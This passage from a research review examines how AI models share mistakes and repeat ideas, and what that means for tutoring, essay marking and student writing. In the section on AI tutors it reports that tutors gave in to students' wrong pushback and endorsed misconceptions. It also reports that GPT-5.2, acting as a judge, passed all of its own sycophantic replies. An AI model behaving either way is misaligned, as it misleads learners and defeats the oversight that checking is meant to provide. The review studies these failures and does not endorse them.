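| Two unrelated models of average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Same company | +2 | +7 |
| Same architecture (the design of the network) | No data | +8 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 | +5 |

The HELM column is closer to the choice a school faces because it covers the big providers' commercial models. In that column, whether two models came from the same company mattered much less than how accurate they were. Two leading models from rival companies would tend to share more of their wrong answers than two mediocre models from the same company.

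On Hugging Face, shared origins mattered more, probably because many of the models there were made by individuals modifying a few popular ones, such as Qwen and Llama. "Same architecture" is also a loose category, since it groups Falcon3, from an institute in Abu Dhabi, with Meta's Llama.

The newest models on HELM's list were from the generation of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 60% figure may be wrong for the models that schools use today. Hossain and colleagues included newer models in their study of AI judges. Among the most capable models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models, so switching providers did not make errors more independent.

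Pairing one of these leading models with a weaker open-weight model, which anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07. Part of that drop may come from the difference in error rates. If one model errs much more often than the other, the two can't share most of its mistakes, which limits how high the correlation can go.

### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so plain agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, which they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

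CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose each is right on 80% of questions with four options. They would both be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), for a total of 65.3%. If they agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree exactly as often as their accuracies predict. The full version uses the probability a model gives to each option, so a model that splits its probability between two answers counts as partly agreeing with both.

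Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open-weight models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend appeared on two sets of questions and in all 14 subjects of the larger set. One alternative measure, based on the distance between the models' probabilities, showed no such trend. Kim and colleagues found a similar trend, but both studies drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so they aren't fully independent.

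More accurate models may share fewer mistakes even if their errors are more correlated, because they make fewer mistakes overall. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) separates these two effects. If two models are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, both will be wrong on 5.5% of questions. If each is wrong on 30%, both will be wrong on 11.1%, even with a ρ of only 0.1. A school that chose the second pair because its errors were less correlated would be worse off, with about twice as many questions that both models get wrong.

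Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different families made little practical difference. They gave 15 open-weight models from five families true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

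### Errors about the future

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, without the outcomes. The error correlations between the models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). The models had probably learned some outcomes in training, but the average correlation was still 0.78 without the 154 most suspect questions.

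Much of this correlation could arise without any shared misconception. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who know nothing and answer 50% to every question would both be too low by 0.5 whenever the event happens and too high by 0.5 whenever it doesn't, so their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

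Spiro then looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers. They also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro accounted for that, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was too small to tell apart from zero.

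This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Some of its "after" forecasts date from as early as February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when many forecasters may not yet have tried it. The Metaculus community was also considerably more accurate than any of the three models, whereas a pupil usually asks an AI tutor about something she doesn't know.

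### Where shared mistakes could come from

The best experimental evidence concerns preference training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards answers that people, or other models, prefer. Begin and colleagues, who found that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, also compared Tulu 3 models before and after this training. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 among copies of a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 among copies of a larger one. The developers had changed little else between the two versions, so preference training is very likely the cause.

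But these are copies of one model, and copies can become more correlated just by becoming more consistent. If a model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, its copies will often differ. Once training makes it give the same answer every time, the copies agree. The experiment doesn't show that training leads different companies' models to the same answer. Begin and colleagues tested four model families and found a correlation of 0.40 between models from different families, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model, but they had no before-and-after comparison for the cross-family pairs.

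In a small test, Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 with Llama 3.1 and Mistral, first as base models and then in versions tuned to follow instructions. CAPA rose from 0.04 to 0.17 between Falcon3 and Llama, and from 0.02 to 0.16 between Falcon3 and Mistral. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models on similar sets of instructions. But instruction tuning often includes more than preference training, and two pairs of models are too few to separate the effects of each part.

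Overlapping training data is perhaps the most obvious explanation, since developers all train on large parts of the public internet. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth, several companies' models may learn it. Begin and colleagues' questions test common misconceptions, so they would be especially likely to reveal errors of this kind. Models may share errors less often on other subjects than the results suggest.

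Spiro offers some indirect support. Before ChatGPT existed, the Metaculus community tended to overestimate the probability of "yes" in the same subject areas as the models later did, as one would expect if the models had learned from human writing. The correlation was 0.87, but it was based on only five subject areas and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). A direct test would train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and see whether their errors diverged. None of these studies ran such a test, which would be very expensive at the scale of a commercial model.

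Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which could pass one model's mistakes to another. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly for this reason, but their results would still include any model trained on a rival's answers. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Similar web data alone seems unlikely to produce such a close match, but the cause can't be determined from the answers.

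Differences in architecture seem to reduce shared mistakes less than one might hope. One version of Falcon3 uses Mamba, a different architecture from the transformer that most language models use. Among the instruction-tuned versions, the Mamba model was more similar to the transformer version of Falcon3 (CAPA of 0.11) than to Llama or Mistral (about 0.06). This is again a single small comparison, but it suggests that a model's training data may matter more than its architecture.

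### Tempting answers and hard questions

All these explanations assume there is excess agreement to explain. The size of that excess depends on the null model, which sets how much agreement would occur anyway. Kim and colleagues' null model treats every wrong option as equally attractive, but writers of real exam questions choose wrong answers that a careless or half-informed person would pick. Two pupils who had never met might well choose the same one more than 33% of the time.

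Models can also favour an option because of its position. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for patterns in 24 models' answers that differences in overall ability didn't explain. The largest was a preference for particular answer letters, which persisted even when Ali reordered the options. This pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably doesn't explain much of the agreement between leading models. Only a small excess remained without that model.

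*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tests for shared errors using a null model that accounts for each AI model's tendency to choose certain wrong options. GPT-4.1 and Claude still sometimes gave the same wrong answer, and did so consistently when asked again. However, the test had only 46 questions, and in one comparison both models were wrong on just 12, too few for a statistically significant result.

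*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead sets a separate baseline for each question, based on how often other models agree on a wrong answer. This accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. But if every model has learned the same misconception, the baseline will include the agreement it causes, and the misconception will look like an ordinary tempting answer.

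Difficulty raises a similar problem. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard. Each model is right on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and within each group their mistakes are independent.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Each model's mistakes | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Questions both get wrong | 5 | 125 | 130 |

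The two models are each right on 70% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 9% of questions (0.3 × 0.3). They actually both fail on 13%, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.19, because both are more likely to fail on hard questions. Neither model has influenced the other, and they share no special fault.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, took this objection to the leaderboards. Garg had also worked on the leaderboard study with Kim, so this is partly a researcher challenging his own earlier result. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

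chance of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. In their main analysis, Jo and colleagues gave each answer option its own values, so the method allows for wrong options that are hard to reject.

When Jo and colleagues adjusted their null model for each question's difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared on both leaderboards. Some pairs of AI models that had looked strongly correlated even agreed slightly less than the new null model predicted. Goel and colleagues had already tested a different question, whether difficulty explained why similarity rose with accuracy. It didn't seem to, because similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions.

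### How a uniform set of models hides its own faults

The models may still share mistakes for reasons other than the difficulty of the questions. Difficulty isn't known in advance, so Jo and colleagues had to estimate it from the models' own answers, and a flaw the models share could make a question look hard. Similarly, if every pupil in one class gets question 7 wrong, the question may be hard, or their teacher may have taught the topic wrongly. An examiner can't tell which until pupils from other classes take the same test.

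Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem using OpenAI's models, which are likely to be similar to each other. When they analysed only those models, the correlations looked like noise, because the method had classed the questions they all failed as very hard. As they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the correlations among OpenAI's models began to appear. The same thing happened with 57 simple models that predicted people's incomes. The 40 models of one type seemed unrelated until the researchers added other types to the analysis.

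Researchers have to decide which kinds of agreement between models to treat as normal, because statistics alone cannot settle it. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement, so a researcher who keeps adding explanations will eventually find no monoculture. They recommend that researchers justify their choice of null model in advance, include models from varied sources, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

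One analysis found some monoculture among the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They fell into two clusters, which matched developer and model family better than strengths in particular subjects. The results for HELM were inconclusive. Its models differed mainly in overall ability, which could mean that they are independent and the questions vary in difficulty, or that the models are too similar to provide a useful contrast. HELM is the leaderboard that includes the big commercial providers, so it remains unclear whether there is a monoculture among the models that matter most to schools.

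### Why the learner is harmed either way

When two AI tutors both give a pupil a wrong answer, the harm is the same whether the cause is a hard question or something else. In the example of the 1,000 questions, each tutor gets 30% wrong. But of the 300 questions the first tutor gets wrong, the second also gets 130 wrong, or 43%, although nothing connects the two models except the difficulty of the questions.

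Her own risk may be higher than the average suggests. People tend to ask for help with what they find difficult, and if the same things are difficult for the models, most of her questions will come from the hard half. Both tutors fail on 25% of the questions in that half, nearly three times the 9% that their overall accuracy implies. The questions that are hard for a pupil only partly match those that are hard for a model, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 25%.

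The cause of a shared mistake matters more when a pupil is choosing a second source. If two models have learned the same myth from the web, a model with different training data might contradict them. If the question is hard for every current model, a third one of similar ability probably won't help much, and she would do better to ask her teacher.

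## Which mistakes do AI tutors and AI markers share?

The clearest tendency AI markers share is to give student work lower marks than human markers do. AI tutors also share failures, such as giving in when a pupil wrongly insists that her notes are right. However, two tutors with the same overall failure rate may fail in different situations. The evidence is more limited than for leaderboards because people have to judge what the right mark or reply would have been, and they often disagree.

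### Markers that agree with each other more than with people

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges on 5,003 judgements from nine sets of material that people had already marked. One set was essays by English learners from the ELLIPSE collection, and another was students' answers to chemistry questions. Most of the others were chatbot conversations and replies.

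Three of the judges were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and report their confidence but write no explanation. One might hope that this different design would lead to different mistakes.

Seven of the nine sets used graded levels, and on all seven the judges agreed with each other more than with the human marks. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the learner essays, Jev and the three language models had an average agreement of 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the human marks.

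The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets and checked how the language models judged the same work. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also made most of these errors. A school that used a second AI marker to check the first one's most confident marks would therefore have caught few of the mistakes.

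Some of these mistakes are debatable. Of Jev's confident errors, 72 were on work that several people had rated, and those raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72.

The excess was also much smaller on the learner essays than on the other sets. Across all of Jev's errors there, the language models repeated its answer only 8.6 percentage points more often than expected, and there was no excess for the Decider's confident errors. But the expected rate already includes any harshness the judges share, and they were all much harsher than human raters on these essays. Human raters put 36.3% of their judgements in the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. A pupil whose essay was marked down by one of these judges would probably have got a low mark from the others too.

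Part of the gap comes from rounding. Nearly half of the human marks fell halfway between two levels, and the study rounded them up. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the judges may also have lacked conventions that the human raters knew, but they didn't test whether example essays would help. The Decider did much better on these essays. In one mode, it matched the human mark 51.0% of the time, about as often as one human rater matched the average of the others, so AI markers don't have to be this harsh.

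### Which work loses marks

In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), six open-weight models marked 92 diagrams that first-year students had drawn in a software design exam. Each diagram showed the parts of a software system and how they relate, and the mark scheme had 40 one-point criteria. Most of the models marked more harshly than the teaching assistants. On average, Qwen3-80B gave about 3.5 points less out of 40 (0.087 per criterion), GLM 4.7 gave about 1.8 points less, and Gemma3-27b gave almost the same marks as the assistants.

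The models were good at recognising simple parts of the system, such as "User". They did worst on the criteria for the "Maintenance Operator", which the exam question introduced near the end. Their agreement with the teaching assistants on those criteria fell to between 55% and 60%. They also struggled with multiplicities, the labels for how many of one thing can belong to another, which they often read more strictly than the assistants did.

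On the hardest criteria, most models withheld points that the assistants had awarded, while Gemma tended to be more generous than the assistants. If a university had checked Qwen's marks against Mistral's, it would probably have found many of the same deductions in both. Checking them against Gemma's would have exposed more of those deductions, but Gemma would also have awarded some undeserved points.

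Harsh marks can also be correct. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (Ting and O'Briain, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with human graders on 40 homework scores from ten students. Both models were stricter than the humans, especially with weaker students. Ting and O'Briain reviewed the deductions and concluded that, in most cases, the humans had missed real errors, such as mistakes in matrix calculations that Claude caught. Gemini's deductions were less reliable, and it sometimes penalised students heavily for acceptable ways of presenting a graph.

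### What AI tutors get wrong

AI tutors' factual error rates vary widely by model. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) used GPT-5 to check tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes. GPT-5 rated only about half of the replies from SocraticLM, a specialised tutoring model, as factually correct. Even that score was partly due to SocraticLM often asking generic questions, which contain little that could be wrong. GPT-5's own replies scored highly, though they were also marked by GPT-5.

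Tutors can also miss a misconception because the pupil's answer is right. A pupil working out (−8) − (−5) might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be negative because both numbers are. She gets −3, which is correct, but the same reasoning gives the wrong answer for (−5) − (−8). Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied 20,964 real answers from a mathematics platform and found 343 that were correct but based on flawed reasoning. Two of the dataset's 15 questions accounted for 71% of those 343 answers.

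Imran and Bulathwela tested five models on the same 61 right answers with flawed reasoning. Two small models they had trained for the task caught fewer than 58%, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 84%. Two Llama models caught about as many as Gemini, but wrongly flagged 32% and 45% of sound explanations, compared with Gemini's 6%. Flawed reasoning behind a right answer is so rare that even Gemini would raise about four false alarms for each real case. The easiest remedy may be to change the numbers in the question, which would help whichever model a school uses.

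Pupils can also talk a tutor out of a correct explanation. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) found that the way a student phrases a question can substantially change a model's accuracy. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested how GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to pushback in 2,268 scripted dialogues. In each one, a student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back. The researchers counted how often the tutor's next reply endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction.

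| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced jargon that didn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Claimed that notes or a teacher agreed | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to call the answer wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All dialogues | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two tutors' totals are almost the same, but only the appeal to notes or a teacher worked about equally well on both. Claude might therefore give a firmer answer to a pupil who wants reassurance, and GPT-5.2 might give a firmer answer to one who has picked up some impressive vocabulary. This is a modest reason to think that a second tutor would help, since it comes from only two models and invented students.

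The same experiment gives a stronger reason to worry about using AI to check AI. GPT-5.2 and Claude each judged all the replies, and the researchers decided the cases where the two models disagreed. As a judge, GPT-5.2 passed all 322 replies in which it had given in as a tutor. It flagged about 5% of Claude's replies, while Claude flagged about 14% of both tutors' replies. A vendor that tested a GPT-5.2 tutor with GPT-5.2 as the only judge would have found no problem.

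### Whose work is misread?

AI markers were harsh on the ELLIPSE essays, but they don't always mark second-language writers down. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Liu, Qi and Lu, who adapted GPT-3.5 to mark 880 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The adapted model was more lenient than human raters towards Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers, and most lenient towards German speakers. Whether an AI marker is too harsh or too lenient seems to depend on the model and how it is set up.

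AI markers' scores can also depend on the language of the work. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), all eight AI evaluators tested gave the same content different scores in different languages. For the general-purpose models, the gap was about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Such a gap could matter in a bilingual school where some pupils write in English and others don't.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as tutors by having each teach the same simulated student while changing one line about who the student was. Cues about first language and immigration changed the quality of the tutoring more than cues about gender or family income. The four more capable models all showed wide gaps between groups, and the smallest model was the most consistent. Dialect wasn't among the cues, so it is unclear whether pupils who write in a regional or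 ethnic dialect face the same problem.

Evidence on unusual but correct methods is also limited. The Llama models' false alarms show that an AI marker can reject sound reasoning, but not that unconventional reasoning is rejected most often. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system's feedback on early undergraduate proofs was comparable to that of human experts, but had significant gaps on more advanced and unusual questions. An unusual question is different from a pupil's unusual solution to an ordinary one, but a marker that relies on familiar patterns might fail at both.

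AI-writing detectors, which many universities use to look for cheating, offer a clearer example of several systems misjudging the same people. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If their errors were independent, we would expect all seven to flag at most three of the same essays.

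The likely cause is that these detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. Checking any of those 18 essays with the other six detectors would have produced the same accusation each time. The detectors date from early 2023, so the 61% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate of the products that universities use now.

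### Which errors cancel out

Marking errors are partly random and partly systematic. A random error might cost a pupil two marks this week and give her two next week. A systematic error pushes her marks the same way every time. If the systematic part is b and the random part has a standard deviation of s, the typical error in her average over n assignments is:

typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

Suppose a marker is always 3 marks too low for a particular pupil, with a random error of 8 marks on top. The typical error on one assignment is about 8.5 marks. Averaging over 16 assignments reduces it to 3.6, and averaging over 100 reduces it to 3.1. It can't fall below 3, because averaging reduces only the random error.

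One marker's consistent bias can still cancel out if a pupil has many markers. Suppose she has eight teachers who don't consult each other, each either 3 marks too generous to her or 3 marks too harsh. Their biases would typically shift her overall average by only about 1 mark (3/√8). If all eight use the same AI marker and it is 3 marks too harsh on her writing, her average will be 3 marks too low.

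A school can correct harshness that affects everyone equally by moving its grade boundaries. When Ting and O'Briain adjusted for the models' strictness, students would generally have received the same letter grades as before. Moving the boundaries doesn't remove the disadvantage of a pupil who loses marks because of how she writes, since it helps her classmates just as much. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that the size of the bias varied with the aspect of writing being marked, so a single correction may not suit even the average pupil.

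In the diagram study, mistakes on separate criteria partly cancelled out in each student's total, and four of the six models matched the assistants better on totals than on individual criteria. This makes the grade more accurate but doesn't correct the feedback. A student who loses a point for a correct label and gains one for a wrong label gets two misleading comments, even though the total is accurate.

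Human markers are an imperfect standard. On the ELLIPSE essays, a human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters only 51.4% of the time. Ting and O'Briain's human graders penalised the same omission differently from one student to the next. Human raters may also share biases. Their agreement with each other on the ELLIPSE essays was about 0.50, higher than the 0.38 among the AI judges, perhaps because they knew the same marking conventions. Replacing AI markers with people therefore wouldn't guarantee independent errors, although a pupil with many teachers may have one who reads her work differently.

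### One scoring system, 145 districts

In 2025, automated scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in MCAS, the Massachusetts state tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reported that the errors affected 145 districts. The state said an average of one or two students were affected per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. The state blamed a temporary technical issue, so the cause was probably a fault in running the system rather than a bias against a kind of writing.

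A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent re-marked three of the essays. One score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third essay had received 0 out of 7 when she thought it deserved 6. The state's contractor then rescored the affected essays, and the state resolved the problem by early August.

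People also read 10% of MCAS essays to check the automated scores. If that was a random sample taken after the fault began, it would have included about 140 of the wrong scores. They would have been hard to notice among 75,000 checked essays because human and automated scores must often differ for ordinary reasons. The teacher had the advantage of knowing what her pupils could do.

Texas shows how hard it is to separate machine errors from human errors. The state has used an automated engine, which officials say isn't generative AI, to score written answers on its STAAR tests since December 2023. Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that schools asked for 64,489 reading tests to be rescored in spring 2026, and that human scorers raised more than 13,300 of the scores. Computers had given 58% of the raised scores originally, and people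 had given 42%.

People review only a quarter of the exam scores, so 42% is a surprisingly large share. Human scorers weren't necessarily worse, though, because they may have received the harder answers, and districts chose which tests to submit. The corrections also raised 11 districts' official ratings, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026).

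Texas estimates that scoring every essay by hand would cost another $15–20 million a year. Other states face similar cost pressure. GovTech reported that New Jersey has moved away from having both a person and a machine score each piece of writing. This saves money but removes a routine comparison that could reveal a fault before the scores reach schools.

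## Do students who use the same AI write and think more alike?

AI models often produce the same ideas as well as the same mistakes, and students who take ideas or whole paragraphs from a model tend to produce more similar work. Students who mainly ask it to explain things may not. There is least evidence on whether students keep thinking alike after they stop using the AI.

### How similar are the models' answers?

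In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They chose 100 requests based on people's real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models.

To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If we picture two lists, A and B, as arrows, the similarity of the texts is the cosine of the angle between them:

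similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

Two texts score 1 for similarity if the vectors representing them point the same way, and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

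In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models. The answers fell into two groups, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. A pupil who tried a second company's chatbot for a fresher metaphor would probably still have been given a comparison to a river.

### Is a similarity of 0.8 high?

The answer depends on the null model, as it did for shared errors. Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because two answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and usually a format, whoever writes them.

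Schaeffer and colleagues built a harder comparison from the original study's data. They looked for pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as describing time as a river and describing it as a thief. They used an AI model, Claude Fable 5, to sort some of the answers by main idea. As a second method, they grouped answers by their embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
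|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embeddings) | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But 61% is still about three times the 20% and about twice the 32%, so the harder comparison explains only part of the repetition.

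It is hard to tell how much of the remaining repetition is peculiar to AI. All the answers came from AI models, so any style the models share would make even their different ideas look alike, and the comparison would hide some of the repetition. Jo and colleagues had the same problem when they analysed only OpenAI's models. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people might choose that metaphor nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of those they received had come from language models.

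They also counted the ideas directly in 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of these answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% mentioned a weaver. The rest included comparisons to a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. These other comparisons contradict the description of two groups, but the answers still varied little. If 30 pupils each asked one of these models for a metaphor about time, about 24 would get a river.

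Counting how many different ideas appear can be misleading, because most of them may be rare. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore calculated how many equally common ideas would give the same variety:

equivalent number of ideas = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is idea i's share of all the ideas given. Suppose 28 of 30 pupils give the same cause for the fall of Rome and the other two each give a cause of their own. The class gave three different causes, but the formula gives about 1.3. The metaphors about time scored 6.2, largely because some answers listed several metaphors. Answers with only one metaphor scored 1.9. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, so a pupil writing about friendship or food might get a less predictable suggestion.

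### What a different prompt changes

Jiang and colleagues tried a setting that makes a model's choice of words less predictable, but the answers remained very similar. They concluded that developers needed to change how they train models in the version of their paper that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, but in another version they describe training as one part of the remedy.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested an easier option, rewording the request. One of their five rewordings told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings.

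The effect on ideas was less clear. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The equivalent number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Claude also couldn't identify a main idea in 39–45% of the new answers, up from 20%, so some of the extra variety may have come from stranger wording. The researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

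*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) reports a larger gain from a technique that pushes a model's answers away from the consensus. The technique made the answers 85–167% more diverse in meaning. In a trial with 16 people who regularly used AI for creative work, 11 said they would use the technique's strong version for multiple tasks, compared with 3 for the ordinary alternatives.

Students are unlikely to ask an AI for something different unless they know that the first answer they get is a common one. A vendor could add a request for variety to the product's standing instructions, which would help students who never think to ask. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) tests another option, giving students a second assistant.

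### Earlier studies of people writing with AI

Students can reject or rework what a model offers, so their work won't necessarily be alike even if the model repeats itself. Some teachers have still noticed repetition in students' work. According to KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’*, Bruce Maxwell, a computer science professor at Northeastern University, saw the same phrases and even the same commas while grading exams for an online course.

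Experiments have shown that AI help can make people's work more alike. In 2023, Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model tuned to follow instructions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI-generated ideas made individual stories seem more creative to readers but made the stories more similar to each other.

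*Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity* (Moon, Green and Kushlev) used a much larger sample, 2,200 college admissions essays, to measure how much each additional essay added to the variety of the collection. Human essays kept adding new ideas at a higher rate than GPT-4 essays.

A later study, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared personal statements from 372,793 applicants written before and after ChatGPT's release. The statements written after the release used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas. For example, two applicants might both write about learning resilience from a sports injury, with one calling it a "formidable setback" and the other a "crushing reversal". Raters judged the later statements more creative, apparently because of the richer vocabulary.

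Other things changed between the two periods. In 2023 the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions, which may have altered what applicants chose to write about, and the shift in the essays was strongest among minority applicants. But Moon and colleagues also ran controlled experiments, which support the view that AI was at least partly responsible. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that essays AI revised stayed more distinct than essays it wrote from scratch.

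### Two newer studies with different answers

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), Inoshita, Omura and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays three times, with a different instruction each time. The essays were about car-free cities or the US Electoral College. GPT-5 then scored the originals and the rewrites on several features, including cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, and a measure of how many viewpoints an essay includes and how well it combines them.

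For each feature, the researchers compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting:

homogenization index = 1 − (variance after / variance before)

An index of 0.78 means rewriting removed 78% of the variance, and a negative index means the scores moved further apart. The table gives the change in variance for four of the features.

| Feature | "Improve this essay" | Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | Rewrite it in your own way |
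|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

The choice of instruction affected depth of argument most. A vague request for improvement made the essays more uniform in depth, while specific advice affected some essays much more than others. The average score for range of viewpoints rose under all three instructions, most of all when the instruction asked for counterarguments. The variance of that score increased mainly among essays on the Electoral College and hardly changed among those on car-free cities.

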